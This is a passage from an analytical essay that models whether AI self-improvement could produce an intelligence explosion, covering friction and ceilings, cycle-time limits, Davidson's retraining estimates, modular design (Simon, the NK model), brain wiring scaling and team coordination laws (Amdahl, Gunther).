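In every row, friction grows faster than returns, as the sceptical claim requires, and there is a ceiling. But the claim doesn't specify how high the ceiling is. In the last row, growth accelerates until the system is 250,000 times as capable as at the start, which most people would call an intelligence explosion. The first row is harder to classify, because whether it counts as one depends on what a system with a hundred times the starting capability can do.

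The systems also reach half their ceilings at almost the same time. Without friction, capability would become infinite at month 20, and with little friction it follows nearly the same path until it is close to the ceiling. A low ceiling therefore gives people hardly any more time to react than a high one, although the resulting system is much less capable.

The ceiling's height is extremely sensitive to how much faster friction grows than the gains. With *d* fixed at 0.1, the ceiling is 10 if friction rises as *A*^2.5 and 100 if it rises as *A*². If friction rises as *A*^1.6, only slightly faster than the gains, the ceiling is ten billion. If it rises exactly as fast as the gains, there is no ceiling, and the date when *A* becomes infinite moves only from month 20 to month 22.

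Friction that grows faster than the gains stops growth only if it eventually catches up with them. Friction might rise from 1 percent of the gains towards 50 percent without ever exceeding 50 percent. It would then grow faster than the gains at every point but never stop growth. If both follow power laws, friction with the higher exponent always catches up eventually.

The same equation describes the self-accelerating device in Chollet's AI Podcast interview. Air drag rises roughly with the square of speed, so it is a subtracted friction with an exponent of 2. Chollet's engine responds to acceleration, but if we assume for simplicity that its thrust rises in proportion to speed, the device speeds up exponentially at first and then levels off at a top speed inversely proportional to air density. If the top speed is 100 metres a second near the ground, it is 1,000 metres a second where the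 air is a tenth as dense (ignoring complications near the speed of sound).

If the engine were more responsive, with thrust rising as the 1.5 power of speed, the same thinning of the air would raise the top speed a hundredfold. If thrust rose faster than the square of speed, it would keep exceeding drag once the device was accelerating, so the air would impose no limit. Chollet's claim that drag stops the device therefore holds only if thrust rises slowly enough with speed. His analogy shows how a ceiling can arise, but it doesn't show whether AI research resembles the weaker engine or the stronger one.

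### When growth becomes infinite

In the simple equation, growth is either at most exponential or becomes infinite at a finite date. To find out how far this division depends on the choice of a power law, Ord allowed the speed of growth to be any function *f*(*A*) of capability.

Climbing a small step in capability takes a time equal to the size of the step divided by the speed at that level. The time needed to climb all the way from the starting level *A*₀ is the sum of these small times:

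*t*\* = ∫ d*A* / *f*(*A*), taken from *A*₀ to infinity

If this total is finite, growth is singular, meaning capability becomes infinite at a finite date. Ord calls a finite total the blow-up condition. He adds that *f*(*A*) must stay above zero at every level on the way, because growth stops wherever *f*(*A*) reaches zero. The system with subtracted friction fails this requirement because its *f*(*A*) reaches zero at the ceiling.

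When *f*(*A*) is *A*², each doubling takes half as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. When *f*(*A*) is *A*, each doubling takes the same time, so infinitely many would take an infinite time. Functions such as *A* × log(*A*) lie between these two. With that function, each squaring of capability takes the same time, so a system that went from 10 to 100 in one year would reach 10,000 in the second year and 100 million in the third. Its percentage growth rate rises without limit, but its capability remains finite at every date.

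Growth of this kind could arise if AI researchers learn a little from one another. If *A* is the number of researchers and each one's output is proportional to log(*A*), their combined output is proportional to *A* × log(*A*). Ord notes that the futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred this form to higher powers of *A* because he could not see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. But only a narrow range of functions produces such growth. If log(*A*) is squared, growth becomes singular, while a little duplicated research or a slight shortage of good ideas can make it exponential or slower. Ord says he would have treated the possibility as a footnote if the equation had not left out the length of each round.

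### Growth in rounds

The equations so far treat improvement as continuous, as if a system benefited from each discovery at the moment it was made. But somebody has to train a model, redesign a chip or at least rewrite a program before one improvement can help with the next. Ord compares this to feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel back, and the volume rises in steps of that duration. A continuous equation is good enough for most purposes when the steps are that short, but rounds of AI development can last months or years.

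The difference between improvement in rounds and continuous improvement is greatest for the fastest kinds of growth. Suppose each round adds the square of current capability. A system that starts at 1 then reaches 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million in five rounds, and its capability remains finite after any finite number of rounds. Under the corresponding continuous equation, d*A*/d*t* = *A*², capability becomes infinite at the end of the first round, when the system that improves in rounds has only doubled.

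No function, however steep, can produce singular growth if each round takes the same time, because only a finite number of rounds fit before any given date and each adds a finite amount. The same holds if rounds get shorter but never fall below some minimum. For growth to be singular, the cycle time (which Ord calls generation time) must shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite period.

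The theorem in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* states this exactly. Let *T*ₙ be the length of round *n*. Growth is singular if and only if both of the following are true:

- The sum *T*₁ + *T*₂ + *T*₃ + … is finite. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the ancient philosopher whose paradoxes involve completing infinitely many steps.
- Capability would pass every finite level if the rounds continued forever. This is the boundlessness condition.

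Exceeding one condition doesn't make up for failing the other. Suppose round *n* takes 1/*n* months, so the rounds last 1 month, then a half, then a third, and so on. Their total length grows without limit, so capability would not become infinite at any finite date, even if every round multiplied it by 2 to the power *A*, an extremely high rate of gain.

Now suppose round *n* takes 1/*n*^1.01 months, which is only slightly shorter, and adds 1/*n* to capability. All the rounds together take about 101 months, but the gains add up without limit, so growth is singular.

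The second process would look unimpressive for a long time. After a million rounds and 13 and a half months, its capability would be about 14 units higher than at the start, and each round would last about two seconds. The first process would pass every known physical limit within a handful of rounds. Whether growth is singular is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous it is. The theorem is more useful for identifying which quantity has to keep changing for growth to accelerate as it does in the continuous equations.

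Doubling time differs from cycle time because it depends on both the length of a round and the gain it brings. If rounds stay at three months but each brings a larger percentage gain than the last, the doubling time falls towards zero even though the cycle time never changes. Growth is then super-exponential but doesn't reach infinity in a finite time. Ord thinks we should expect this intermediate kind of growth by default from a strong feedback loop, because it requires only that percentage gains rise, not that the length of rounds shrinks towards zero.

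### Solomonoff's machines and a minimum cycle time

Ray Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985) presents an early model in which cycle time shrinks to zero. The cost of computing was halving about every four years, and Solomonoff assumed that the speed of this decline was proportional to the number of computer scientists. Once artificial computer scientists doubled that number, the cost would halve every two years, and cheaper computing would make it possible to run still more artificial scientists.

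His equations include how much people spend on the machines. If spending is high enough to match the whole human community with machines in the first year at starting prices, capacity becomes infinite after 4.62 years. This takes 11.11 years with a tenth of that spending and 21.51 years with a hundredth. Cutting spending by a factor of a hundred therefore makes the wait less than five times as long, because falling prices soon make up for most of the missing money.

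Solomonoff wrote that such infinities usually show that the equations are breaking down, and he identified the weakest assumption as the continued exponential fall in the cost of computing. Until then the fall had relied on a series of radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to large-scale integrated circuits. He saw several more coming, enough to continue the fall for several orders of magnitude, but his only basis for assuming it would continue beyond that was past performance. He still thought that growth by a factor of at least 100 in about 11 years was very likely.

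In Ord's simpler version, the first doubling of computing speed takes two years. The digital researchers then run twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third half a year, and so on. The times add up to four years, by which point speed has doubled infinitely many times.

Now suppose that no doubling can take less than a quarter of a year, for example because people need at least that long to build and install new machines.

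| Year | Speed without a minimum | Speed with a minimum of 0.25 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 8 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | infinite | 32 |
| 5 | | 512 |
| 6 | | 8,192 |

The minimum cycle time removes the singularity. At year 4, the second system is 32 times as fast as at the start, and from then on its speed grows exponentially, doubling four times a year, which is a sixteenfold increase every year. This is still fast growth, since the original machines took two years to double once.

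At the minimum cycle time, the growth rate depends on the gain per round. If each round took a quarter of a year, a 10 percent gain per round would raise capability 46 percent a year, and a tenfold gain would raise it ten-thousandfold a year. If each round added the same absolute amount, growth would be linear. The minimum cycle time is therefore not enough to predict the speed of an intelligence explosion, although it does rule out the most extreme curves.

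### How long a round takes in practice

AI development contains loops of very different lengths. According to Ord, replacing the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades, improving pretraining (the long first stage of training a model) takes months, and rewriting a scaffold takes seconds. The fast loops will probably run out of useful changes unless the slower ones keep supplying better models and chips.

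Davidson examined the most important of the middle loops in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which he describes as a rough research note. He estimated that training a leading model takes about three months and that the gap between leading models is one to two years. On those figures, training takes up an eighth to a quarter of the cycle. If AI did all the other work instantly and training still took three months, the cycle would become four to eight times shorter, and developers could shorten it further only by shortening the training run.

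AI companies could use some of their progress to train models faster. When researchers find a way to train an equally good model with half the computation, a company normally uses the saving to train a better model. It could instead train an equally good one in half the time, if it can still spread the work over all its chips.

Davidson's median estimate is that, once AI has fully automated AI research, software efficiency would have to double about five times before the pace of progress doubled. With retraining, it would have to double six times, because developers would use one doubling to halve the length of the training run. This lowers *r*, the exponent in the equation at the start, from 1.2 to about 1.17, which is still above 1, and the acceleration takes about 20 percent longer.

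Retraining has a larger effect when progress would otherwise have been very fast. If one doubling of software were enough to double the pace of progress, retraining would raise the requirement to two doublings, and the acceleration would take twice as long. On this analysis, retraining never prevents acceleration, because adding one doubling to any finite requirement leaves *r* above 1.

Davidson also ran a simple numerical model in which half the computing power goes to research and half to continual retraining. The results below give the number of months until capability becomes infinite in the equations. The initial speed of progress also differs somewhat between the rows.

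| Software doublings needed to double the pace | Without retraining | With retraining, first run 30 days | With retraining, first run 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

In the numerical model, retraining makes the process two to three and a half times as long, far more than the 20 percent increase in the first calculation. The effect is larger because the model assumes that training runs still take 100 days when AI suddenly takes over research, with software progress already about ten times as fast as in 2025. The first calculation assumes that developers shorten their runs gradually as progress speeds up, so training is less of an obstacle by the time AI does all the research. Davidson concludes that an explosion lasting less than ten months is unlikely unless training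 runs have already become much shorter or developers can make large gains without retraining.

The delay could be larger still. Both of Davidson's calculations let training time shrink without a minimum, which is why capability can still become infinite. If cycle times eventually stop shrinking, as Ord expects, the 20 percent figure no longer applies, because it describes how long a steady acceleration takes. A full cycle also includes testing and deploying a model, and these steps might have minimum lengths too.

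However, Davidson's first calculation assumes that research and training can't happen at the same time. A company can keep looking for better methods while it trains a model, so some of the training time doesn't delay its research. It can also improve existing models through better prompts, scaffolds and shorter stages of further training. Forethought adds that the length of a training run is partly a business decision. Companies weigh the value of finishing early against the price of computing power, and if a model became outdated within weeks, they would have a strong reason to choose shorter runs. Shorter runs might, though, produce a smaller improvement per round.

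Training runs can therefore be shorter than three months, but the evidence doesn't show how much shorter developers could make them while still getting large gains. Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their cycle times, especially for pretraining and for the later stage in which models learn from tasks with checkable answers. These reports would show whether cycle times are falling and whether they have begun to level off.

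### Returns measured over a limited range

A researcher could try to measure *r* directly by observing how much faster progress becomes as capability rises, and predict an explosion if *r* is above 1. The usual measure is elasticity, the percentage change in the speed of improvement for each 1 percent change in capability. In the simple equation, elasticity equals *r* at every capability level, so one good measurement at any level would show whether *r* is above 1.

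But the equation guarantees this only because it assumes that *r* never changes. The systems with subtracted friction show how that assumption can fail. When capability reaches 10, elasticity is 1.484 in the system with a ceiling of 10,000, 1.498 in the one with a ceiling of a million, and 1.5 in a system with no friction. A researcher would have to measure the second decimal place correctly to tell the first two apart, and the third to detect friction in the system with a ceiling of a million. Ord describes existing measurements of AI capability as rough and noisy, and even precise data up to that point would not determine the shape of friction at higher levels.

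It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and rule out a singularity too early. Suppose the speed of improvement is √*A* + *A*²/1,000,000. Up to a capability of 100, the second term is negligible and elasticity is about 0.50, so the system seems certain to fizzle. Once capability passes 10,000, the second term is larger, and growth eventually becomes singular. Something like this could happen if a source of improvement mattered only for very capable systems.

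Rising percentage growth can mislead in the same way. Ord points out that if monthly growth rises from 10 to 20 to 30 percent and keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, capability never becomes infinite at a finite date. A modeller who assumed a power law would mistake those first three figures for hyperbolic growth and calculate a date for infinite capability.

The blow-up condition and the theorem about rounds both concern the whole path from the starting level to infinity, so returns measured over a limited range cannot show whether growth will explode. Faster growth over one part of the path can outweigh slow growth over another, and strong returns at the beginning can disappear later. Ord would also look at how elasticity has been changing, and at how quickly and how far developers can reduce the cycle time.

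## Interactions among the parts of a growing system

A common explanation for friction is that a more capable system has more parts, and each new part can interfere with the others. Chollet makes a similar point in a passage MIRI quotes, writing that "a brain with smarter parts will have more trouble coordinating them". *Link (+ scattered notes): Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*, a sympathetic response to his essay, describes the problem in terms of networks. As a network grows, the number of links between its points grows much faster than the number of points.

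If every point links to every other, the number of links grows faster than the number of points. If each point links to only three others, the number of links grows in proportion to the number of points. The argument therefore depends on which interactions we count and how many of them matter.

### Pairs and subsets

A system with *n* parts has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, since each of the *n* parts can pair with *n* − 1 others and this counts every pair twice. It has 2^*n* subsets, since each part is either in a subset or out of it.

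| Parts | Possible pairs | Possible subsets |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 190 | about a million |
| 100 | 4,950 | about 10^30 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | about 10^301 |

The number of pairs grows quadratically, roughly quadrupling when the number of parts doubles, while the number of subsets grows exponentially, doubling with each added part. People who make the argument informally often confuse the two, describing conflicts between pairs of parts but citing the exponential growth of subsets. A computer could quickly check all 4,950 pairs of a hundred parts if each check were simple, but checking all the subsets at a trillion a second would take about 40 billion years.

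Suppose that capability is proportional to the number of parts, and that developers must check each new part against every existing one. Adding a part then takes ten times as much work when the system is ten times as large. If developers do a constant amount of work per year, the system grows as the square root of time. If the system does the checking itself, and its capacity for checking is proportional to its size, it grows linearly. This mechanism would produce the linear progress Chollet expects.

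The same self-checking system can grow at very different rates, depending on how many interactions each new part adds. If each new part needs checking against only a fixed number of others, the system grows exponentially, but if developers had to check every combination of parts, growth would slow to roughly the logarithm of time.

### Modules and near-decomposability

Engineers usually avoid checking every part of a system against every other by dividing the system into modules that affect one another only through agreed interfaces. A hundred ungrouped parts form 4,950 pairs. In ten modules of ten, they form 45 pairs inside each module, and the modules form another 45 pairs, for a total of 495. Grouping a thousand parts in the same way at three levels leaves 4,995 pairs out of 499,500. At each size there are about five pairs per part, so with repeated grouping the number of pairs grows linearly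 instead of quadratically.

Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, argued that most complex systems we encounter have this kind of structure, and explained why with a story about two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, who make watches of a thousand parts each. Tempus assembles each watch in one go, and an unfinished watch falls apart whenever he puts it down to answer the telephone. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch, so when he is interrupted, he loses only the unit he is working on.

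If the chance of interruption is 1 percent for each part added, Simon estimates that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long as Hora to finish a watch. An exact calculation gives about 2,000 times, because Tempus places an average of 2.3 million parts per finished watch and Hora about 1,170. If the chance is only 0.1 percent, Tempus takes one and a half times as long. Stable units matter most when work is likely to be disturbed many times before it is finished.

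Simon's other example is a search problem in which a burglar must open a safe with ten dials, each with a hundred settings. If he tries combinations blindly, he needs about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right setting, he needs about 500. The clicks let him solve the problem one dial at a time, even though the number of possible combinations is the same. An AI developer gets the same kind of help whenever a test of one component reliably predicts how well it will work in the whole system.

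Real systems rarely divide this cleanly. Simon calls a system nearly decomposable if the interactions between its subsystems are weak but not negligible. In the short run, each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others. In the long run, it depends only on their aggregate behavior. Simon's example is a building with well-insulated walls between rooms and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. A few hours after a disturbance, the cubicles within each room have about the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After several days, the temperature is about the same throughout the building. Once the temperature within each room has evened out, one thermometer per room is enough to predict the remaining changes.

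This is a good general reply to the claim that growth in size must bring unmanageable complexity. Simon also argues that we should expect such structure because only systems with stable intermediate forms have time to evolve. A later simulation of evolving logic circuits by Arthur and Polak supports him. According to *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016), they showed that more complex designs could not be reached without designs of intermediate complexity.

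Near-decomposability can fail in several ways, though. Some subsystems interact strongly with nearly all the others, as Simon acknowledges consumption does in an economy. A shared memory system or training dataset could do the same in AI. Physical separation doesn't guarantee independence either, because, as Simon observes, nerve cells and telephone wires may carry strong interactions over long distances. *Simon on complexity* (2013) adds that in non-linear systems, small differences in starting conditions can lead to large differences in outcome. A weak influence from another module is then no longer safe to ignore.

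Simon's evidence may also be biased. He admits that if important systems are complex without being hierarchical, we may largely fail to notice or understand them. People have mostly built systems they can understand, so those systems provide little evidence about whether the best possible AI designs are modular. A designer that could keep track of more interactions might choose a less modular design because it performed better, and would then find it harder to improve.

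### Search among interacting parts

The biologist Stuart Kauffman's NK model, from the late 1980s, gives an exact way to vary how much the parts of a system interact. The system has *N* parts, each with two possible forms. How well a part works depends on its own form and on the forms of *K* other parts. A simple search changes one part at a time and keeps any change that improves the whole.

When *K* is zero, the search can settle each part separately and always reaches the best design. When *K* is *N* − 1, every part depends on all the others, and a single change gives the whole system a new random value. The search then gets stuck at any design that is better than all *N* of its neighbours, as one design in *N* + 1 is on average. With 20 parts, the search can get stuck at about 50,000 of the roughly one million designs.

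As fully connected systems grow, the typical dead end also gets worse, until it is hardly better than a random design. This doesn't happen if *K* stays small while *N* grows. A larger system is therefore not necessarily harder to improve if its parts don't also become more dependent on one another.

A search could escape a dead end by changing several parts at once, but there are many combinations to try. With 20 parts, there are 190 ways to change two and 1,140 ways to change three. A system that understood why two parts conflict wouldn't need to try them all, but the NK model doesn't represent such understanding.

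Kauffman later worked with Auerswald and others on a model of how manufacturers improve production. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, simplified that model enough to calculate how quickly a technology improves. The technology has *n* components, each with a cost, and each component affects *d* components, counting itself. Every attempt at improvement has three steps:

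1. Pick a component at random.
2. Draw new random costs for all *d* components that it affects.
3. Keep the new costs if their total is lower than before, and otherwise discard them.

After many attempts, the total cost falls in proportion to the number of attempts raised to the power −1/(*γd*), where *γ* measures how hard it is to improve a single component. The exponent doesn't depend on *n*, the number of components, so adding components prolongs the slow start but doesn't change the long-run rate.

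Improvement is harder when each component affects more of the others, because a bad draw for one can cancel out a good draw for another. With *γ* = 1, once costs have halved, a new draw for an isolated component is half as likely as before to be an improvement, and a new draw for a cluster of three is an eighth as likely. The table shows the consequences.

| Components each one affects (*d*) | Total attempts needed to halve the cost again | Total attempts needed to cut it tenfold |
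|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times as many | 10 times as many |
| 2 | 4 times | 100 times |
| 3 | 8 times | 1,000 times |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 10 billion times |

So the exponential in the model is in *d*, not in the size of the system. If attempts are proportional to cumulative production, the row for *d* = 3 implies that costs fall by about 20 percent each time cumulative production doubles, which McNerney and colleagues describe as a common figure in industry.

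The result also fits the growth equation used earlier. If capability is the inverse of cost and the number of attempts per month stays constant, the exponent *r* is 1 − *γd*, which is 0 for isolated components and −2 for clusters of three. For a self-improving system to grow exponentially, its attempts per month would have to rise as capability to the power *γd*. With clusters of three, a system twice as capable would need to make eight times as many attempts per month, which is demanding. With clusters of ten, it would need to make about 1,000 times as many, which is unrealistic.

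Bottlenecks appear when some components affect more neighbours than others. A component can improve when a developer redesigns it or any component that affects it, so its long-run pace depends on whichever of these affects the fewest others. The slowest component gradually accounts for most of the total cost and sets the pace for the technology. In one simulation, the slowest of seven components could improve only as part of a cluster of at least four, while every other component had an easier way to improve. Costs stayed flat for long periods and then dropped sharply. Progress was much steadier when several components were equally slow. A plateau in such a system may therefore reflect a delay before one difficult improvement rather than a limit on further progress.

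These results assume random trial and error. McNerney and colleagues note that an intelligent designer should do better by using knowledge of science and of earlier designs. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* likewise criticises this family of models for leaving out the exchange between science and technology. Designers in the model also can't rearrange the dependencies, which is how real engineers often improve a product. McNerney and colleagues proposed comparing the connectivity of real designs with their rates of improvement, but didn't do so. They also note that *γ* is hard to measure separately. Finally, the model assumes that improvement has no ceiling, since it lets costs fall arbitrarily close to zero.

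The model is still useful because it shows that the friction argument depends on how many other parts each part affects. For the argument to hold, this number would have to grow as AI systems become more capable, not just the total number of parts. The AI systems that do the research would also have to be unable to reduce these dependencies or search more cleverly despite them.

### Large programs and machine learning

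Software is a good place to study how the parts of a growing system interact, because programs can grow for decades. The computer scientist Meir Lehman began studying the growth of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the late 1960s and later proposed a series of "laws" of software evolution. According to one, a program in real use must keep changing or become steadily less useful. According to another, a changing program becomes more complex unless somebody works to prevent it.

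Lehman and his colleagues described the growth of some industrial programs with a formula in which each release adds an amount inversely proportional to the square of the program's size. Reaching twice a given size then takes about eight times as many releases. This corresponds to *r* = −2 in the growth equation, which is severe friction. But Michael Godfrey and Qiang Tu reported in 2000 that the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had been growing faster than linearly for years. Much of its new code was in device drivers, which connect the system to particular pieces of hardware and depend little on one another. Near-decomposability would lead us to expect such growth, although lines of code are a poor measure of what a program can do.

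Under Lehman's law of increasing complexity, a system becomes more complex as it changes unless people work to prevent it. Programmers can simplify old code, write more tests and repair interfaces, but they often postpone such work because it is tedious and adds no new features. AI agents could do a lot of it at low cost, but they could also add code much faster than anyone simplifies it, so cheap programming labour might make the problem better or worse.

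Machine learning has a special version of the problem, which David Sculley and colleagues at Google summed up in 2015 as "changing anything changes everything". If engineers change one of a model's inputs and retrain the model, it may rely differently on all its other inputs. Changes to settings or to the selection of data can have similar effects. Even a more accurate component can make the overall system less accurate, if its remaining errors coincide more often with those of other components. Sculley and colleagues drew these lessons from engineering practice and didn't measure how quickly such entanglement grows with the size of a system.

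Entanglement inside a modern neural network is less of an obstacle than one might expect from the number of connections. A network with a billion adjustable weights has about 5 × 10^17 pairs of weights, but developers don't have to examine any of them. The standard training method calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the network's error, then adjusts all the weights slightly. The work per training example grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights, not the number of pairs. Because the weights interact, training requires many small adjustments.

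Developers' choices about training are harder to handle in this way. Twenty yes-or-no decisions about architecture, data and training settings allow about a million combinations, and comparing them may require separate training runs. Researchers can test the decisions one at a time, but the gains may differ when the changes are combined. Ten changes that each reduce the computation needed by 5 percent would together save about 40 percent if their effects were independent. The actual saving could be much smaller if the changes interfere with one another, or larger if some help others.

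A company could measure this directly by comparing the gain from combining several changes with the sum of their individual gains, and checking whether the combined gain becomes a smaller fraction of that sum from one generation of models to the next. For AI agents that maintain software, it could record how often a change passes its own tests but breaks something elsewhere, and whether this happens more often in larger programs. OpenAI's estimate of how many research tasks its agents complete unaided doesn't measure conflicts with the rest of a system, because these may appear only after the task is over.

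### The wiring of larger brains

Biologists have found that the connections between regions take up a larger share of the brain in mammals with larger brains. Grey matter contains the cell bodies of neurons, and white matter contains the long fibres that link distant regions. *A universal scaling law between gray matter and white matter* (Zhang and Sejnowski, 2000) reported that white matter grows disproportionately faster than grey matter as mammalian brains get larger. *The Scaling of White Matter to Gray Matter in Cerebellum and Neocortex* (Bush and Allman, 2003) compared 45 species and found that white matter in the neocortex, the layered outer part of the brain, rises as grey matter to the power 1.28. A neocortex with ten times as much grey matter would therefore have about 19 times as much white matter. In the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, the exponent was only 1.13.

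These results support the idea behind Chollet's remark, since larger brains devote a greater share of their volume to long-distance wiring. But the volume of that wiring grows far more slowly than the number of pairs of neurons. Primates allow the clearest comparison because the volume of their cortex is roughly proportional to its number of neurons. Wiring every pair of neurons together would require an exponent of about 2 or more. *Frontal White Matter Volume Is Associated with Brain Enlargement* reports an exponent of 1.18 in monkeys, apes and humans (95 percent confidence interval 1.06 to 1.30).

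Brains avoid quadratic growth in connections by leaving most pairs of neurons unconnected. According to *Principles underlying mammalian neocortical scaling* (Changizi, 2001), the share of all neurons to which a single neuron connects falls as grey matter grows, with an exponent of −1/3, so an eightfold increase in grey matter halves the share. Yet any two neurons remain at most about two connections apart. Larger brains also contain more of the thick, insulated fibres that carry signals quickly. According to *Functional trade-offs in white matter axonal scaling* (2008), the fastest fibres carry a signal across the neocortex in 1 to 5 milliseconds in animals from shrews to whales.

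The overhead of size also depends heavily on the design. *Different scaling of white matter volume, cortical connectivity, and gyrification* found that cortical volume rises as the number of neurons to the power 1.65 in rodents and 0.97 in primates. Ten times as many neurons take up about 45 times the volume in a rodent cortex, but only about nine times the volume in a primate one. A researcher who had studied only rodents might have concluded that a cortex with as many neurons as ours was impractical. *White Matter Volume and White/Gray Matter Ratio in Mammalian Species* disputes that white matter follows any universal law.

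For artificial systems, the most relevant comparison may be with computer chips. In many circuits, the number of wires leaving a block of components rises more slowly than the number of components inside it, a pattern called Rent's rule. *Efficient Physical Embedding of Topologically Complex Information Processing Networks* proposes that brains follow a similar rule, and that this explains why white matter outgrows grey matter. If so, both brains and circuits need more wiring per component as they grow, but sparse connections keep the total well below what connecting every component to every other would require.

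None of these studies tests Chollet's exact claim, however, because they compare brains with more tissue, whereas he referred to brains with smarter parts. The volume of white matter doesn't show whether a better component might need more communication because it produces more useful information, or less because it can solve more of a problem by itself.

### Why brains grew anyway

Adding parts to a system can be worthwhile even when coordinating them takes a lot of resources. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, considers what can be inferred from evolution about the benefits of a larger brain. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains and use roughly 20 percent of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same work with only 19 percent. If additional thinking were of little use, or additional neurons produced little additional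 thinking, natural selection should favour a smaller brain, with the saved energy going elsewhere, for example to the immune system.

Yudkowsky infers from the growth of hominid brains that better neural algorithms made extra brain tissue more valuable. Similarly, cheaper lighting can lead people to use so much more of it that they spend more in total, which economists call the Jevons paradox.

He also considers how a bottleneck could have produced the opposite result. Suppose every meal needs a bun and a hot dog. Each bun takes one unit of work, while the first hot dog takes one unit, the second two, and so on. Nine meals take 54 units. If buns took no work, ten hot dogs would still take 55 units, so 54 units wouldn't be enough for a tenth meal. Similarly, a great improvement in one part of the brain might not have allowed more thinking if another part scaled badly. Hominid brain growth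 is evidence that our ancestors weren't in that situation for most of the period.

Human evolution is a strong argument against the claim that coordination costs must outweigh the benefits of more parts. It also counts against the claim that each small gain in intelligence requires an exponential increase in hardware, since early hominids evolved into humans without needing brains a hundred times larger. Yudkowsky thinks most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees lies in their algorithms.

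But a fourfold increase is only two doublings, and Yudkowsky acknowledges that we can infer very little from it about the size of the returns. Human brains don't seem to have faced strong selection for greater size in recent evolutionary history, and Neanderthals may have had larger brains than we do. Wide heads make childbirth difficult, which might explain part of this, but he isn't sure this actually limited brain size. Further growth could therefore have stopped being advantageous partly because of coordination, or for entirely unrelated reasons.

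Yudkowsky sees no sign that each further improvement in hominid intelligence took evolution ten times as long as the last. But he also thinks selection for intelligence probably became stronger during this period, which could have kept progress steady even as improvements became harder to find.

Some of the benefit may also have been a one-time gain, because a better individual brain became more valuable once people could use language to share and accumulate knowledge. Yudkowsky accepts that humans have crossed thresholds like this one but doubts that we have crossed them all, because an AI system could copy its skills perfectly or rewrite its own code. This seems a fair reason to expect further gains, though we can't infer from it how large they would be.

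Chollet offers a different sign of strain. People with very high IQs are more likely to have certain mental illnesses, and he suggests this may be no coincidence. In his reply for MIRI, Yudkowsky says he would expect exceptionally clever chimpanzees to have more neurological disorders too, because evolution adapts a species to its usual conditions and unusual individuals are more likely to malfunction. Those disorders wouldn't mean that chimpanzees were close to the highest possible intelligence.

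The history of the brain is also a reminder that interactions can be helpful as well as harmful, which the combinatorial argument leaves out. Yudkowsky points out that better algorithms and extra hardware each make the other more valuable. He compares this to a million-dollar innovation that improves all of a company's processes by 1 percent, which is a terrible investment for a ten-million-dollar company and a great one for a billion-dollar company. A system with a hundred parts has 4,950 pairs that might conflict or combine usefully, and counting them doesn't show which will be more common as the system grows.

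## Coordination among many researchers or AI agents

A company that automates AI research could run thousands of copies of its best model at once, so its research workforce could grow much faster than any human laboratory's. How much this speeds up the next round of improvement depends on how well the copies work together. Workers can interfere with one another, much as the parts of a single design do, and doubling their number rarely doubles their output.

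### Why twice the workers do less than twice the work

Some tasks must happen in order. Nobody can test a program before it is written, and extra analysts don't help while an experiment is still running. Workers also duplicate one another's efforts, which economists call the stepping-on-toes effect. If 100 researchers each pick one of 100 equally promising ideas at random, they will try only about 63 different ideas. They could avoid this by sharing their plans, but that would take time away from research.

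The best-known statement of the problem comes from Frederick Brooks, who managed development of OS/360, the IBM operating system that Lehman studied. In his 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month*, Brooks wrote that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Experienced workers have to train the newcomers, and somebody has to divide up the remaining work again. A larger team also has many more pairs of people who may need to talk. Brooks admitted that his law was a gross oversimplification. It also applies only to late projects, since people who join at the start have time to make up for the work lost to training them.

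Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, covers only the problem of tasks that must happen in order. Suppose *N* workers can share a fraction *p* of a job, while the rest is work for one. Together they finish the job faster than a single worker by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*N*)

If *p* is 95 percent, 10 workers are 6.9 times as fast as one, 100 workers are 16.8 times as fast, and no number of workers can be more than 20 times as fast. If *p* is 50 percent, no number of workers can be more than twice as fast as one.

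In Amdahl's law, an extra worker never does any harm. The performance analyst Neil Gunther added a cost for communication, and called the result the universal scalability law:

throughput = *N* / (1 + *a*(*N* − 1) + *bN*(*N* − 1))

Throughput is the amount of work done per day, relative to what one worker does. *a* is the share of the work that only one worker can do at a time, and *b* is the extra work needed to keep each worker consistent with each of the others. When *b* is zero, the formula is Amdahl's law, with *a* equal to 1 − *p*. The table uses invented values of 0.05 for *a* and 0.0001 for *b*.

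| Workers | Throughput without the *b* term | Throughput with it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| 97 | 16.7 | 14.4 |
| 300 | 18.8 | 12.0 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 6.6 |
| 10,000 | 20.0 | 0.95 |

With communication overhead included, throughput peaks at about 14 times that of one worker, when there are about 97 workers, and then falls. Although *b* is only a five-hundredth of *a*, its term grows with the number of pairs of workers instead of the number of workers, so it eventually dominates. At 10,000 workers, the team gets less done than one worker would alone.

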